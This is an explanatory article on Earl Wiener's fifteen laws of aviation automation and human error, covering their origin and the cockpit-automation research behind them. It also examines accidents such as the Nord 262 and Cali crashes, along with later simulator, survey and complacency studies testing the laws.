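# Earl Wiener's laws of aviation automation and human error

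## What are Wiener's laws, and where do they come from?

Wiener's laws are fifteen short sayings about aircraft, computers and human error attributed to Earl Wiener, an American researcher in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. They are numbered 17 to 31. The best known, Law 19, is that digital devices remove small errors but create opportunities for large ones.

Wiener was a professor of management science at the University of Miami. For more than two decades he also did research on grants from NASA's Ames Research Center in California, much of it from the jump seat (the observer's seat in the cockpit) on regular airline flights. He died on June 14, 2013, at 80. According to Aviation Week's *Wiener's Laws* (2013), he made sure that all his graduate students could ride a unicycle, which suggests that his laws should not be read too solemnly.

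During those decades, screens replaced most of the separate dials that airline pilots had used to read speed, height and heading. *Flying Glass*, a 2009 analysis of pilots' perceptions, quotes Wiener's 1988 definition of these "glass cockpits": "displays driven by computer graphic systems". Airliners also gained a flight management computer. The crew types in the route as a series of waypoints, which are named points along the way, and the computer can then steer the aircraft from one to the next. On the Boeing 757, the subject of Wiener's largest study of the 1980s, the computer could guide the aircraft from shortly after takeoff until it was slowing down on the runway after landing. Pilots' work therefore shifted from moving the controls to typing, checking and watching.

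### The fifteen sayings

Law 17, the first on the list, covers devices in general, "Every device creates its own opportunity for human error." Law 18 is about unusual equipment, "Exotic devices create exotic problems." Law 19 is about computers, "Digital devices tune out small errors while creating opportunities for large errors." For example, an autopilot holds a heading more steadily than a tired pilot does, even when the heading is wrong. Of all the laws, Law 19 comes closest to a testable prediction, which is that small errors should become rarer and error severity (how bad the consequences of an error are or could be) should increase.

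Law 20 is a deadpan joke: "Complacency? Don't worry about it." Complacency here means watching an automated system less than one should because it usually works, so a complacent pilot has already stopped worrying. Wiener himself did worry about it, and his conference paper *Cockpit Automation* (1985) suggested that the great reliability of the equipment "may be part of the problem".

Law 28 is harder to interpret: "Any pilot who can be replaced by a computer should be." It makes more sense as a standard for pilots, that they should bring something to the cockpit that a computer cannot, than as an argument for removing them. Wiener did not expect airliners to fly without crews. In *Flight-Deck Automation*, Wiener and Curry (1980) judged that the public and politicians would not accept this in the foreseeable future, and predicted that command decisions would stay with the pilot.

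According to Law 29, solving a problem usually creates another, and the most one can hope for is that the new problem is less serious. Alan Price, a retired Delta captain who ran the airline's leadership course for captains, told Aviation Week that he cited this law constantly. Law 30 is the practical advice that follows from Law 19. In it, Wiener takes the Duchess of Windsor's remark that nobody can be too rich or too thin and adds that nobody can be too careful about what they enter into a digital flight guidance system.

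Most of the others are jokes about blame, committees and regulation. Any problem in aviation, however complex, can be blamed on the pilot (Law 21). If a problem has no solution, a committee can always revise a checklist (Law 25). Today's clever optional gadget is tomorrow's Federal Aviation Regulation (Law 31). A few are reversed proverbs, such as the claim that invention is the mother of necessity. "Some are funny and some are dead serious," Asaf Degani, a former student of Wiener's, told Aviation Week.

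Several of the jokes resemble points in Wiener's published work. In *Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error*, Wiener (1993) cited a worldwide study that attributed about 70 percent of the accidents that destroyed jet airliners to crew error, yet he insisted that good product design was the first defense against such errors. In *Cockpit Checklists*, Degani and Wiener complained that human factors researchers had never properly examined checklists. Wiener also warned in 1993 that adding items to a checklist can make a crew less likely to carry it out properly, so a committee that responds to every hard problem by adding an item may do some harm.

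### How the list reached print

The earliest printing of the numbered list found so far appeared in Aviation Week in July 2013, a few weeks after Wiener's death. Asiana Flight 214 had crashed at San Francisco that month, and people were again asking whether cockpit automation had gone too far. The text came from Degani, who had worked with Wiener on several NASA projects. A note above Law 17 says that numbers 1 to 16 were "intentionally left blank". John Croft, who wrote the article, had no explanation for this. Vice's *Earl Wiener's 15 Forgotten Rules for Computerized Flight*, which reprinted the list, suggests that the gap might be an inside joke or a typing error or, more hopefully, that Wiener left it for other people to fill. Technical manuals print the same phrase on their empty pages, so a joke about aviation paperwork seems the most likely explanation.

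A later magazine article dates the laws to the 1980s. Law 30 is consistent with that date because it uses the term "digital flight guidance system", the name of the equipment on an aircraft that Wiener was studying between 1983 and 1985. But one phrase isn't enough to date all fifteen laws, and Wiener may have collected them over many years.

A close version of Law 19 was in circulation while Wiener was alive. In *Flight Software Effects on the Ground*, a slide deck from a workshop on spacecraft ground systems, Dawes (2012) wrote that automation sometimes creates a situation where "small errors are tuned out, but opportunities for large errors are created". This was some seventeen months before Aviation Week's list appeared. On the line above, the deck cites *Human Factors in Aviation* for the related point that the new errors can have worse consequences than the old ones. Wiener edited that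 1988 book with David Nagel and wrote its chapter "Cockpit automation", so it is a plausible source for the wording. It is still unclear whether the chapter contains the saying itself, and whether Wiener ever published the list.

Wiener certainly published the idea in ordinary prose. In *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, he told a NASA conference in 1990 that automation creates opportunity for "new and more serious forms of human error". Three years later he wrote that computer-controlled flight "may invite large blunders while eliminating the small errors" of manual flying. He named this the Wiener-Curry hypothesis and, a few pages later, reported a simulator experiment that did not support it.

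Testifying before Congress in 1988, Wiener also proposed an "Iron Law", which is serious in tone and not among the fifteen. It states that designing equipment properly for human use is expensive but the buyer pays for it only once, whereas an airline that has to make up for poor design through training and procedures pays every day.

### The research behind the sayings

Renwick Curry, the other name in the hypothesis, was a researcher at NASA Ames. The paper he and Wiener wrote in 1980 started from the beliefs, then common among engineers, that machines are very good at moment-to-moment control and that people are poor at watching machines for rare failures. Many designers concluded that they should automate human error out of the cockpit. Wiener and Curry accepted both beliefs but rejected this conclusion. They doubted that handing a task to a machine always makes the whole system safer,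 and they thought cockpits might already have passed the best level of automation. Engineers could by then automate almost any function, so the useful question was whether they should automate a given one.

They saw benefits in the equipment. They credited the ground proximity warning system, an alarm that sounds when an aircraft is in danger of flying into terrain, with a dramatic fall in such accidents, despite its frequent false alarms. They also cited an analysis in which a 3 percent saving in fuel could raise one large airline's profits by 23 percent. They defined automation broadly, as a machine doing a task in place of a person, so an alarm counts because it takes over the task of watching. Alarms had multiplied because the industry tended to install a new one for whatever had played a part in a recent serious accident. The Boeing 707 had 188 warnings and caution alerts, and the 747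 had 455. Many people in the industry thought that pilots could no longer take them all in. Law 29 describes this pattern, in which fixing one problem creates another.

One accident in the paper could serve as the model for several of the laws. Some propeller aircraft carry a device that senses a loss of engine power on takeoff and feathers the propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the airflow to cut drag. This is automated to keep a hurried crew from shutting down the wrong engine. On a Swift Aire Lines Nord 262 leaving Los Angeles, a hydraulic hose in the sensing mechanism broke, and the device feathered the right propeller although the right engine was running normally. This led the crew to shut down the left engine, the kind of error the device was meant to prevent, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific, with loss of life. Wiener and Curry argued from cases like this, which show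 that automation can provoke errors, but not how often it does so or whether it provokes more errors than it prevents.

Wiener then ran his first large field study, which followed two groups of airline pilots as they moved from older models of the McDonnell Douglas DC-9 to the much more automated DC-9-80. *Computers in the Cockpit* (Wiener, 1983) gave the preliminary findings, and *Human factors in cockpit automation* (Wiener, 1985) gave the full account. All the pilots had long experience of the older DC-9, so they could compare the two cockpits. Wiener focused on their first 200 hours of regular airline flying on the new type, when some of them struggled with the digital flight guidance system, the automatic throttle and other new features. He also examined efforts to keep their manual flying skills from fading. Curry published a companion study, *The Introduction of New Cockpit Technology*,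 in 1985.

For his second, longer field study, *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (1989), Wiener spent three years studying Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. For most of them, it was their first automated aircraft. He asked about training, errors and workload, and whether they agreed with 36 statements about automation. The crews were enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload, their errors and their ability to manage the flight. They split almost evenly on the statement that automation does not reduce workload, because there is more to monitor. In his summary for the 1990 conference, Wiener reported that the equipment worked "as advertised", but that pilots spent less time looking outside near airports and that training dwelt too much on automation at the expense of the basics. He also reported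 that air traffic control kept crews from using some of the aircraft's best features.

Nearly a decade later, Hutchins, Holder and Hayward of the University of California, San Diego, repeated part of the survey for *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*. They used 15 of Wiener's 36 statements and added one of their own. In the fall of 1998 they sent the questionnaire to 2,909 pilots who flew the 757 or the closely related 767 for a large US airline, and they got 562 usable replies. Pilots rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with 3 as neutral.

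| Statement, in short | Mean answer, 1998 | Compared with Wiener's crews |
|---|---|---|
| Automation helps me get the job done | 3.84 | More agreement |
| It frees me to manage the flight | 3.79 | More agreement |
| I am concerned about losing my flying skills | 3.43 | Similar, with more strong agreement |
| Things still happen that surprise me | 3.37 | Slightly less agreement |
| Setting it up takes me longer than flying by hand | 3.17 | More agreement; opinion split both times |
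| It does not reduce workload | 2.69 | More disagreement; Wiener's crews split almost evenly |
| I sometimes feel more like a button pusher than a pilot | 2.67 | More agreement |
| There are still modes I do not understand | 2.48 | More strong disagreement |

The survey statement closest to Wiener's laws was that pilots make fewer errors with automation, though it didn't cover how severe those errors were. The average response was 3.02, almost exactly neutral. Pilots with more hours in automated aircraft were more comfortable with automation and more likely to say that it reduced their errors. Only one in five pilots returned the survey, and they may have held stronger opinions than the rest.

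Hutchins and colleagues were most struck by how little had changed. Their pilots worked for a different airline and had more than twice as many hours on the aircraft, yet they answered much as Wiener's had. *Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation*, a follow-up by the same team, suggested that pilots share a body of beliefs about automation, and that surveys pick up those beliefs along with whatever each pilot has learned from experience. The researchers had interviewed pilots who were about to train on the Airbus A320, and heard the same concerns from those who had flown automated aircraft and those who never had. To test their explanation, they used the interviews to predict which survey statements pilots would disagree about and which they would not. Nine of the ten predictions fitted the survey, although the team already had its results when they made them. If they are right, the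 surveys are good evidence of what pilots believed about automation but much weaker evidence of the errors they made with it.

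## How can a device that removes small errors cause large ones?

### Law 17 and the Nord 262

Under Law 17, every device creates its own opportunity for human error. Even a device meant to prevent an error can do this, such as the one on the Nord 262 that came down off Los Angeles in March 1979.

The aircraft's automatic feathering system compared air pressures. A turning propeller pushes air backward, so a tube behind it registers a higher pressure than a tube on the fuselage. If the difference disappeared during takeoff, the system cut off the engine's fuel and feathered the propeller, which took about eight seconds. A leak in the hose leading from the tube behind the propeller has the same effect on the pressure as a dead engine, and investigators found that hose broken and badly deteriorated. Wiener and Curry called it a hydraulic hose, but it was a rubber air line, according to the US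 National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1979). The board could not establish when the hose broke, but it judged a leak to be the "most plausible reason" for the false trigger.

The system feathered the propeller automatically, which removed one chance to pick the wrong engine. But the pilots still had to finish shutting down the engine by hand, and they could pick the wrong one then because each engine had its own levers. The system also created more chances for this mistake, because a false trigger started the same emergency procedure as a real failure. Another airline that flew the Nord 262 reported 20 false triggers in under nine months, apparently all on the ground.

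The aircraft had climbed to only about 700 feet when it lost its second engine, and it hit the water roughly half a minute after it began to descend. Three of the seven people aboard drowned. Both engines proved capable of normal operation, so the NTSB concluded by elimination that one of the pilots had shut down the left engine by mistake. The aircraft carried no voice or data recorder to confirm this. The manual had not warned pilots to confirm which engine had failed before shutting one down, and it left out vital information about restarting an engine in the air. The airline later rewrote the procedure so that pilots would first climb to a safe altitude, then shut down the failed engine slowly while one of them guarded the good engine's lever.

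### The steps behind Law 19

The equipment on the Nord 262 malfunctioned, but Law 19 also covers equipment that works perfectly. When a pilot holds a heading by hand, the aircraft repeatedly wanders a few degrees, and each time the pilot sees the needle move and corrects the heading. These errors are small and become visible within seconds. An autopilot connected to a flight management computer removes nearly all of them, but it follows a wrong instruction as exactly as a right one. The aircraft then flies steadily toward the wrong place, without the wandering that might have caught a pilot's attention.

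When a pilot flies by hand, a slight nudge of the controls causes only a slight deviation, at least at first, but a small typing error can cause a large one. Wiener and Curry described a crew who entered their southern latitude as a northern one while setting up an inertial navigation system, which works out an aircraft's position from its starting point and its movements. Neither the crew nor the equipment caught the error until after takeoff, and the aircraft had to turn back because nobody could reset the system in flight.

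Typing mistakes can also take much longer to show. Crews enter most of the route before departure, and a wrong waypoint may have no effect until the aircraft is due to turn toward it. Wiener warned that such errors could lie dormant for hours. He borrowed the psychologist James Reason's comparison to germs that live harmlessly in the body until something triggers an illness. In July 1987, a Delta L-1011 flying to a wrong waypoint came within a few feet of a Continental 747 over the North Atlantic.

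Wiener saw a harmless example in the cockpit of a Boeing 767 about to leave Atlanta for Miami. The route included TEPEE, a waypoint near Tampa, Florida. The captain typed TEEPE, a waypoint near Waco, Texas, and the computer accepted it. On the map display, the route line turned west-southwest instead of running south toward Florida. The crew saw this at once and corrected the entry. Some Boeing 737s of the time had the same computer but no map display, so their crews would have needed another way to find the mistake.

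Wiener called this behavior "dumb and dutiful". The computer was dumb because it accepted a stop in Texas on a flight from Georgia to Florida, and dutiful because it would have tried to fly there. It would probably have warned of insufficient fuel, which would have alerted the crew for the wrong reason.

The computer checked what crews typed, mainly for form. Wiener once watched a crew make five errors while trying to enter a single latitude and longitude because they didn't know the required format. If a crew typed a waypoint name that wasn't in the computer's database, it displayed a message saying so. Such checks don't catch a misspelling that matches a real waypoint somewhere else, and that kind of error can send an aircraft to the wrong place.

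Sometimes the crew can catch the error from a distance reading. In an incident report that Wiener reprinted, air traffic control had cleared a flight directly to Farmington. The first officer correctly entered the code for Farmington, Missouri. About a minute and a half later, the captain entered the code for Farmington, New Mexico, and remarked that it was 1,061 miles away. The remark made the first officer curious enough to check. The map might not have helped, because both Farmingtons were on the planned route and the line to the wrong one could have looked reasonable.

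### The crash near Cali

On the night of December 20, 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 from Miami hit a mountain as it descended toward Cali, Colombia, killing 159 of the 163 people aboard. The *Cali Accident Report* (1996), by Colombia's civil aviation authority, Aeronautica Civil, traced part of the accident to a single letter.

The crew wanted to fly to Rozo, a radio beacon near the runway, which their paper chart identified as "R". Colombia had given the same letter to Romeo, a beacon near Bogota, and the computer's database could hold only one R per country. The data supplier had assigned the letter to Romeo because Bogota was the larger city, so pilots had to type all four letters to call up Rozo. Typing R produced a list of 12 beacons, nearest first, that did not include Rozo. One of the pilots chose the top entry, which the investigators considered a logical choice. It was Romeo,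 about 132 miles to the east-northeast. The aircraft turned left and flew east for about a minute, still descending.

Several other things went wrong that night, and most of them had little to do with the letter:

- The crew had accepted an offer to land on a different runway from the one they expected, which left them too little time to prepare. They also skipped the airline's rule that both pilots must agree to a change of course before entering it.
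- Earlier, the captain had entered a direct course to Cali, and the computer had then dropped every waypoint in between from the display. One of these was Tulua, where the approach began. The pilots were still looking for Tulua after they had flown past it.
- Neither pilot remarked on the continuing descent. They did notice that they were off course and turned right, back toward the runway, but by then there was high ground in between.
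- When the ground proximity warning sounded, the crew applied full power and pulled up, but they left the speedbrakes out. These are panels on the wings that they had raised earlier to descend faster.

The recording ended 13 seconds after the warning began. The aircraft hit trees at about 8,900 feet, close to the top of a ridge, and the investigators could not determine whether it would have cleared the ridge with the speedbrakes retracted.

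Aviation Safety Network, an online accident database, lists the four official contributing factors as the crew's efforts to save time, the speedbrakes, the dropped waypoints, and the different names in the computer and on the charts. The last two are faults in the design of the computer or its data. The wrong letter started the turn toward the mountains, which fits Law 19 well, but it can't account for the deaths by itself. A crew that had more time, or had stopped descending, would probably have survived the same mistake.

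Aeronautica Civil also suggested why the captain kept typing instead of turning to the charts. Airlines had taught pilots that the computer would either work or fail completely. Since the screens were working, the captain probably blamed his own typing for the confusion and expected more typing to clear it up. The equipment's reliability may therefore have made the error harder to recover from.

### Does Law 19 mean that automation is less safe?

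Law 19 doesn't imply that automation makes flying more dangerous overall. In the abstract of *Reflections on Human Error*, Wiener suggested that automation may lead to "fewer, but more critical errors". Whether total harm rises or falls depends on which changes more, the number of errors or their severity.

Total harm is the number of errors multiplied by the average harm per error. In the invented figures below, automation cuts the number of errors from 100 a year to 5.

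| Invented case | Errors per year | Average harm per error | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand flying | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Automation, errors 10 times as harmful | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Automation, errors 20 times as harmful | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Automation, errors 40 times as harmful | 5 | 40 | 200 |

There are now one-twentieth as many errors, so total harm rises only if the average error is more than 20 times as harmful as before.

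The average can also mislead, because it can rise while total harm falls. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 95 of the 100 hand-flying errors cause 1 unit of harm each and the other 5 cause 20 units each. The total is 195 and the average is just under 2. A device that removes only the 95 small errors raises the average to 20 but lowers the total to 100, and nobody makes any new kind of error. Law 19 is the stronger claim that digital devices also create opportunities for large errors. To test it, researchers need to know whether large errors have become more common, as well as whether average severity has risen.

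That may be hard to find out if the large errors are very rare. If one in every 1,000 of the remaining errors caused 30,000 units of harm and the others caused 1 unit each, the average would be about 31, well above the break-even point of 20. But at 5 errors a year, the disaster would happen only about once in 200 years, and in the other years automation would look 20 times safer than hand flying.

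### Law 29 and the ground proximity warning system

Law 29 involves a similar comparison, between the problem a device solves and the new one it creates. The ground proximity warning system is a good test because both problems are fairly clear. Congress made it mandatory in the United States in 1974, after a series of crashes in which crews flew working aircraft into the ground. Early versions gave false alarms and often left pilots unsure which hazard had set off the warning. Later versions identified the hazard.

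A false alarm can cause an accident if the crew believes it. Wiener and Curry described a DC-9 taking off from Denver whose stall warning went off for no reason at about 150 knots. The crew abandoned the takeoff and ran off the end of the runway, injuring some of the passengers. Pilots who hear frequent false alarms might also learn to ignore real ones. On another flight, the ground proximity warning sounded three times during an approach that was much too fast. The captain landed anyway and ran off the runway, seriously injuring one person. Wiener and Curry did not report whether earlier false alarms had influenced the captain.

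The benefit seems to have been much larger. Wiener cited studies that found that crashes into terrain fell in the countries that required the system, and in the United States they had virtually disappeared. The system may not have caused the whole decline. US regulators also responded to these crashes by banning nonessential conversation in the cockpit below 10,000 feet, although Wiener knew of no statistics on whether the ban worked. Even so, the ground proximity warning system looks like the best outcome that Law 29 allows, in which the new problem is less serious than the old one.

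The warning system did not solve the old problem completely. According to *Boeing 757-223*, a case study by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, the system worked normally at Cali and the aircraft still crashed. The accident led to a requirement for a newer kind of terrain warning system in transport aircraft. The NTSB also recommended that newly certified airliners retract their speedbrakes automatically when a crew is pulling up to avoid terrain. Much of the official response was therefore to add more automation.

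### Wiener's remedies

Wiener wanted designers to remove the opportunity for error before anyone relied on training or warnings. He made this point in his "Iron Law" on the cost of poor design. His favorite example was a mechanical fix for control locks, which crews used on the ground to protect an aircraft's control surfaces from wind. Crews sometimes tried to take off with the locks still on, and red ribbons and checklist items did not put an end to this. On the Convair airliners of the late 1940s, designers attached a small block to the lock's lever that kept the pilot from pushing the throttles up to takeoff power until the controls were free.

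Waypoint names can be dangerous too. A controller once cleared a pilot to a waypoint called TOUTU, and the pilot asked whether this meant 22 miles or 22,000 feet. The US aviation regulator changed the name, but Wiener asked why it had kept pairs like TEPEE and TEEPE. In *Management of Human Error by Design* (1987), he argued that regulators should examine the potential for human error before they certify an airliner. At the time, workload was the only human factor they measured.

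For the errors that remained, Wiener proposed error-evident displays, which make a mistaken input easy for the crew to see. His model was the map that exposed the TEEPE error. Such a display works only if somebody looks at it. When investigators of the Cali crash entered R in a simulator, a dashed line pointed off the edge of the map, much as the line to Texas had in Atlanta. But the Cali crew were in a hurry and didn't have the time to look that the Atlanta crew had on the ground. The map can also hide small errors. One crew approaching Atlanta accidentally pushed in a knob while turning it, which made the autopilot hold a heading instead of following the runway's radio beam. They drifted toward the path of a parallel runway, but the drift was too small to see on a map with a 20-mile scale.

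Wiener therefore also wanted computers that would check inputs against the crew's stated goal, which he called goal-sharing. The crew already enters a flight's origin and destination, so the computer could check each waypoint against those and the waypoints on either side, and alert the crew if one lies too far off a reasonable course. Wiener thought this would be fairly simple for the route. The check would have caught TEEPE and probably Romeo, but it might have missed the wrong Farmington, which was on the planned route. Designers would also have to set the limits carefully, because a computer that flagged too many good entries would produce false alarms, as the early ground proximity warnings did.

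Finally, he wanted crews to be able to recover from every error, which the crew with the wrong latitude could not do. Wiener acknowledged that asking for more automation might seem ironic after he had found so much fault with it, but he objected to machines that carried out instructions without checking whether they made sense. He thought designers should treat his own proposals like any other device, looking for new problems that each one might create and testing whether it works both before and after they install it.

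## Have studies borne the laws out?

Wiener helped test his own best-known idea, the Wiener-Curry hypothesis. For *The Impact of Cockpit Automation on Crew Coordination and Communication*, Wiener, Chidester, Kanki and colleagues (1991) had airline crews fly the same trip in simulators of the DC-9-30, which has a traditional cockpit, and its glass-cockpit descendant, the MD-88. If the hypothesis is right, the MD-88 crews should have made fewer small errors and more serious ones, but the severity of errors did not differ significantly between the two aircraft.

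### The 1991 simulator study

Veinott and Irwin (1995), who analyzed the crews' conversations, described the flight in *Communication Methodology Issues in Aviation Simulation Research*. Twelve two-pilot crews flew the DC-9 and ten flew the MD-88, all from one major US airline. They left Atlanta for Columbia, South Carolina, where bad weather forced them to break off the landing. They then had to choose another airport while working through checklists for a generator failure, and eventually landed at Charlotte. The trip took about 80 minutes, and the last 30 were the hard part. Air traffic control messages followed a script so that every crew faced much the same situation.

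An observer in the simulator rated each crew's coordination, task management and handling of the aircraft. Two NASA experts later watched the videotapes and rated the pilots' errors. The pilots also rated their own workload and performance. Wiener reported that two independent analyses of error severity gave the same result.

The differences in performance were small, but they all favored the DC-9 crews. The study therefore doesn't clearly support the first half of Law 19 either, the claim that digital devices remove small errors. The MD-88 crews also rated their workload higher.

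In a 1993 report, Wiener hypothesized that automation changes the nature of error and "possibly increases the severity of its consequences". He conceded in the same report that the evidence was "not entirely supportive" of this hypothesis.

The study could easily have missed a real difference. With groups of 12 and 10, a standard statistical test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap only if the gap is about 1.25 standard deviations. With a gap that large, the average crew in the worse aircraft would make more severe errors than about nine in ten crews in the better one. Veinott and Irwin warned that one scenario, one airline and 22 crews were too narrow a basis for recommendations.

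Rare disasters are harder still to study this way. Even if one MD-88 flight in four ended in disaster, an absurdly high rate, ten crews would have about a 6 percent chance of all landing safely. The real rate that Wiener cited in 1993 was around 0.3 accidents per million flights, so researchers would have to simulate more than three million flights to expect a single accident. An 80-minute trip also leaves little time for a mistyped waypoint to go unnoticed before it has an effect. The result therefore counts against the idea that the typical error on a difficult flight is worse in a glass cockpit, but it provides very little evidence about whether automation has made the rare, very large error more likely.

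The study did find that crews worked together differently in the two cockpits. Allowing for differences in flight time, the MD-88 crews asked more questions, made more observations and gave more replies. Many of the extra questions were about navigation and the aircraft's systems. In a separate analysis of ten busy minutes, Jobe (1994) found that the DC-9 crews kept to the traditional arrangement, in which the captain flies and the first officer navigates, while the MD-88 pilots shared both tasks about equally. The MD-88 crews may have talked more because they found it harder to tell what the aircraft was doing, or because they checked with each other more carefully, but the counts can't show which.

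### Accident records

Accident statistics cover millions of flights, far more than simulator studies can. Airbus's annual accident statistics sort jets into four generations: the earliest jets, jets with more integrated autopilots, glass-cockpit jets with flight management computers, and fly-by-wire jets, in which computers relay the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. Averaged over ten years, each generation has had a lower rate of fatal accidents per flight than the one before. The overall accident rate kept falling as glass cockpits spread, although Wiener had feared in 1993 that it had stopped falling, which with growing traffic would have meant 25 to 30 destroyed airliners a year.

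This is strong evidence against the view that automation has made airline flying more dangerous overall. It is weaker evidence that automation made flying safer, because newer jets also have better engines and terrain warnings, and pilots now train in better simulators. It doesn't refute Law 19, since total harm can fall while a new kind of large error appears. To test the law, researchers would have to sort accidents by the kind of error that led to them and compare the rates between generations of aircraft.

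Accident reports alone give a much darker picture of automation, because they leave out the accidents it prevented. Wiener's account of how errors become accidents helps explain why. Testifying in 1987 after the crash of Northwest Flight 255 at Detroit, he described six "lines of defense" against error. The first is the pilot's own care, followed by the other crew members, secondary cues such as sounds and vibrations, alarms, people outside the cockpit, and finally a machine that acts on its own. Each stops some errors and lets others through, and an error usually causes an accident only if it gets past all six.

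The Northwest crew had tried to take off without extending the flaps and slats, the movable parts of the wing that provide extra lift at low speed. A voice warning should have alerted them, but it failed for reasons that investigators never established. Accident reports include failures like this one but not the flights on which a crew hears the warning and extends the flaps in time. Wiener and Curry likewise wrote that nobody could know how many aircraft and lives the ground proximity warning system had saved.

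Reports of lesser incidents provide some of the evidence. Wiener reprinted accounts of two commuter flights whose crews flew through the altitude assigned by air traffic control. Neither aircraft had an altitude alerter, a device that signals when the aircraft is approaching its assigned height, and both captains wanted alerters made compulsory. But the first officer on one of the flights suspected that the captain had grown dependent on the alerter in a previous aircraft, so the same incident can also be evidence against alerters.

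### The FAA's reviews

In 2013 a working group of FAA and industry experts published a long review of how crews use automated flight systems, based on accidents, incident reports and observations of routine flights. AIN (2014) counted 29 key findings, on subjects including manual flying, the use of automation and confusion over autopilot modes (what the autopilot is set to do, such as hold a heading or descend to a given height). The group found that pilots sometimes relied too much on automated systems and could be reluctant to step in. It also found that pilots frequently dealt with faults and other risks before any harm resulted, which accident reports rarely show. AIN's article suggested that pilots add "automate" to their old rule for emergencies, "aviate, navigate, communicate".

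An earlier FAA study had made some of the same complaints in 1996. It severely criticized pilots' training in modern cockpit equipment and the lack of regulatory guidance on cockpit design, Learmount reported for FlightGlobal. In 2022 the FAA issued an advisory circular on flightpath management, which gives airlines guidance on training pilots to fly by hand, manage automation and monitor the aircraft.

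These problems have persisted for many years, which supports Law 17, that every device creates its own opportunity for human error. Their persistence is less useful for judging Law 19, because a list of the errors crews make with automation doesn't show whether those errors are more severe than the ones they replaced.

### Is complacency a useful idea?

Law 20 is a joke about complacency, but Wiener also questioned the term seriously in a 1981 paper, *Complacency: Is the Term Useful for Air Safety?* Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes the paper as saying that complacency "is caused by the very things that should prevent accidents", such as experience, training and knowledge. If so, more training may not cure it. In 1993 Wiener still listed complacency among the "often vague sources of error", alongside fatigue.

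A vague term is easy to apply after the fact. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch classified accidents and near misses among track workers from 2005 onward and found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75 percent of them, more than any other factor. Aerossurance cautioned that investigators might have been using it as a convenient label. SKYbrary's *Complacency* describes critics' view that the word gives an "illusion of understanding" because it replaces one broad term with another instead of breaking the first into parts that people can examine.

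Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, include complacency among the "hidden states" that engineers use to predict how people will perform. They acknowledge that many such states are hard to define and measure, but argue that they have proved useful in engineering models. Studies of complacency can usefully test whether people watch a machine less when it has worked well, and whether they miss more of its failures as a result.

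Wiener and Curry had made a more specific conjecture in 1980, that moderately reliable equipment "may be quite insidious". They suggested that people who use very unreliable equipment expect it to fail and become good at coping, and that very reliable equipment seldom fails. Equipment in between seems reliable enough to trust but still fails often enough to make that trust risky.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen:

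| Invented device | Failures per year | Share the crew misses | Missed failures per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| Fairly reliable | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| Very reliable | 1 | 60% | 0.6 |

The crew is least watchful with the very reliable device, but the fairly reliable one causes the most trouble. With different numbers, the fairly reliable device might not be the worst, so whether the conjecture holds depends on how quickly watchfulness falls as reliability rises.

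### The complacency experiments

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh described the best-known experiment on this in their 1993 paper, *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Volunteers worked on a simplified flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The system sometimes missed a fault, which the volunteers were supposed to catch. It caught a constant share of the faults for one group and alternated between a high and a low share for the other.

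The group whose system had constant reliability caught only about a third of the faults that the system missed, while the group whose system varied in reliability caught about four-fifths. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes. When volunteers had only the gauges to watch, they caught the missed faults very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied. People could therefore watch the gauges, but when they had other work to do, they relied more on a system that behaved consistently.

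This supports the broad idea behind Law 20 better than it supports the 1980 conjecture. The study mainly compared steady and changing reliability, and even at its best the system missed about one fault in eight, which would be far too many for a real airliner.

Later reviews came to similar conclusions. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and concluded that complacency appears when several tasks compete for people's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't remove it. Gemma Innes-Jones, in a 2012 conference paper that Aerossurance describes, found complacency most likely with systems that people perceive as highly reliable, and worse when the work is demanding. She thought investigators should drop the label and ask whether the person had missed a risk or had noticed and accepted it. Better information could help in the first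 case but might do little in the second.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised a more basic objection in 2000. A person can't watch several things at once all the time, and it makes sense to look less often at whatever seldom goes wrong. Even someone who divides their attention perfectly will therefore miss some failures. A missed failure proves complacency only if the person was checking less often than the best strategy required.

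For example, a fault might show on a gauge for 10 seconds, while a pilot's other duties make one glance every 30 seconds the best use of their time. The pilot would miss two-thirds of these faults without being complacent. The constant-reliability group missed roughly the same share in 1993, but the match is a coincidence because the numbers in this example are invented. To call that group complacent, researchers would need to know how often its members looked at the gauges and how often they should have.

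The objection is a good one, but the main finding stands. The other group had the same duties and caught far more failures, so the pattern of reliability did change how well people caught them. The experiment can't establish whether anybody was at fault. Moray and Inagaki thought that blaming the operator was a mistake in any case, because "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

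### What airline pilots say they check

Experiments with volunteers may not apply to airline crews, who have training, procedures and a colleague to check their work. Hemant Bhana surveyed about 275 pilots at one US airline, who estimated how often they deliberately made various checks on the automation (AeroSafety World, 2010).

| Check | Make it 86–100% of the time | Make it 0–15% of the time |
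|---|---|---|
| Programmed route matches the flight plan or clearance | 89% | 0% |
| Mode is right when starting or ending a climb, or in similar maneuvers | 76% | 0% |
| Right waypoint selected when several share a name | 61% | 5% |
| Mode is right after a runway change or similar reprogramming | 54% | 6% |
| Map view shows the aircraft going to the right waypoint after a direct clearance | 32% | 38% |
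| Mode is right after an interruption | 20% | 13% |

The answers varied widely from one check to another, whereas a general attitude of complacency might be expected to make pilots neglect all the checks to a similar degree. Bhana argued that the airline's manual explained much of the difference. It included an instruction for each pilot to verify the route independently, but very little about checking the mode after an interruption. Clear instructions may well help, though some checks are also easier or more obviously important than others, and pilots may overstate how careful they are. About four in ten pilots did not say they made the check in the third row nearly every time, and that check could have caught the wrong beacon at Cali.

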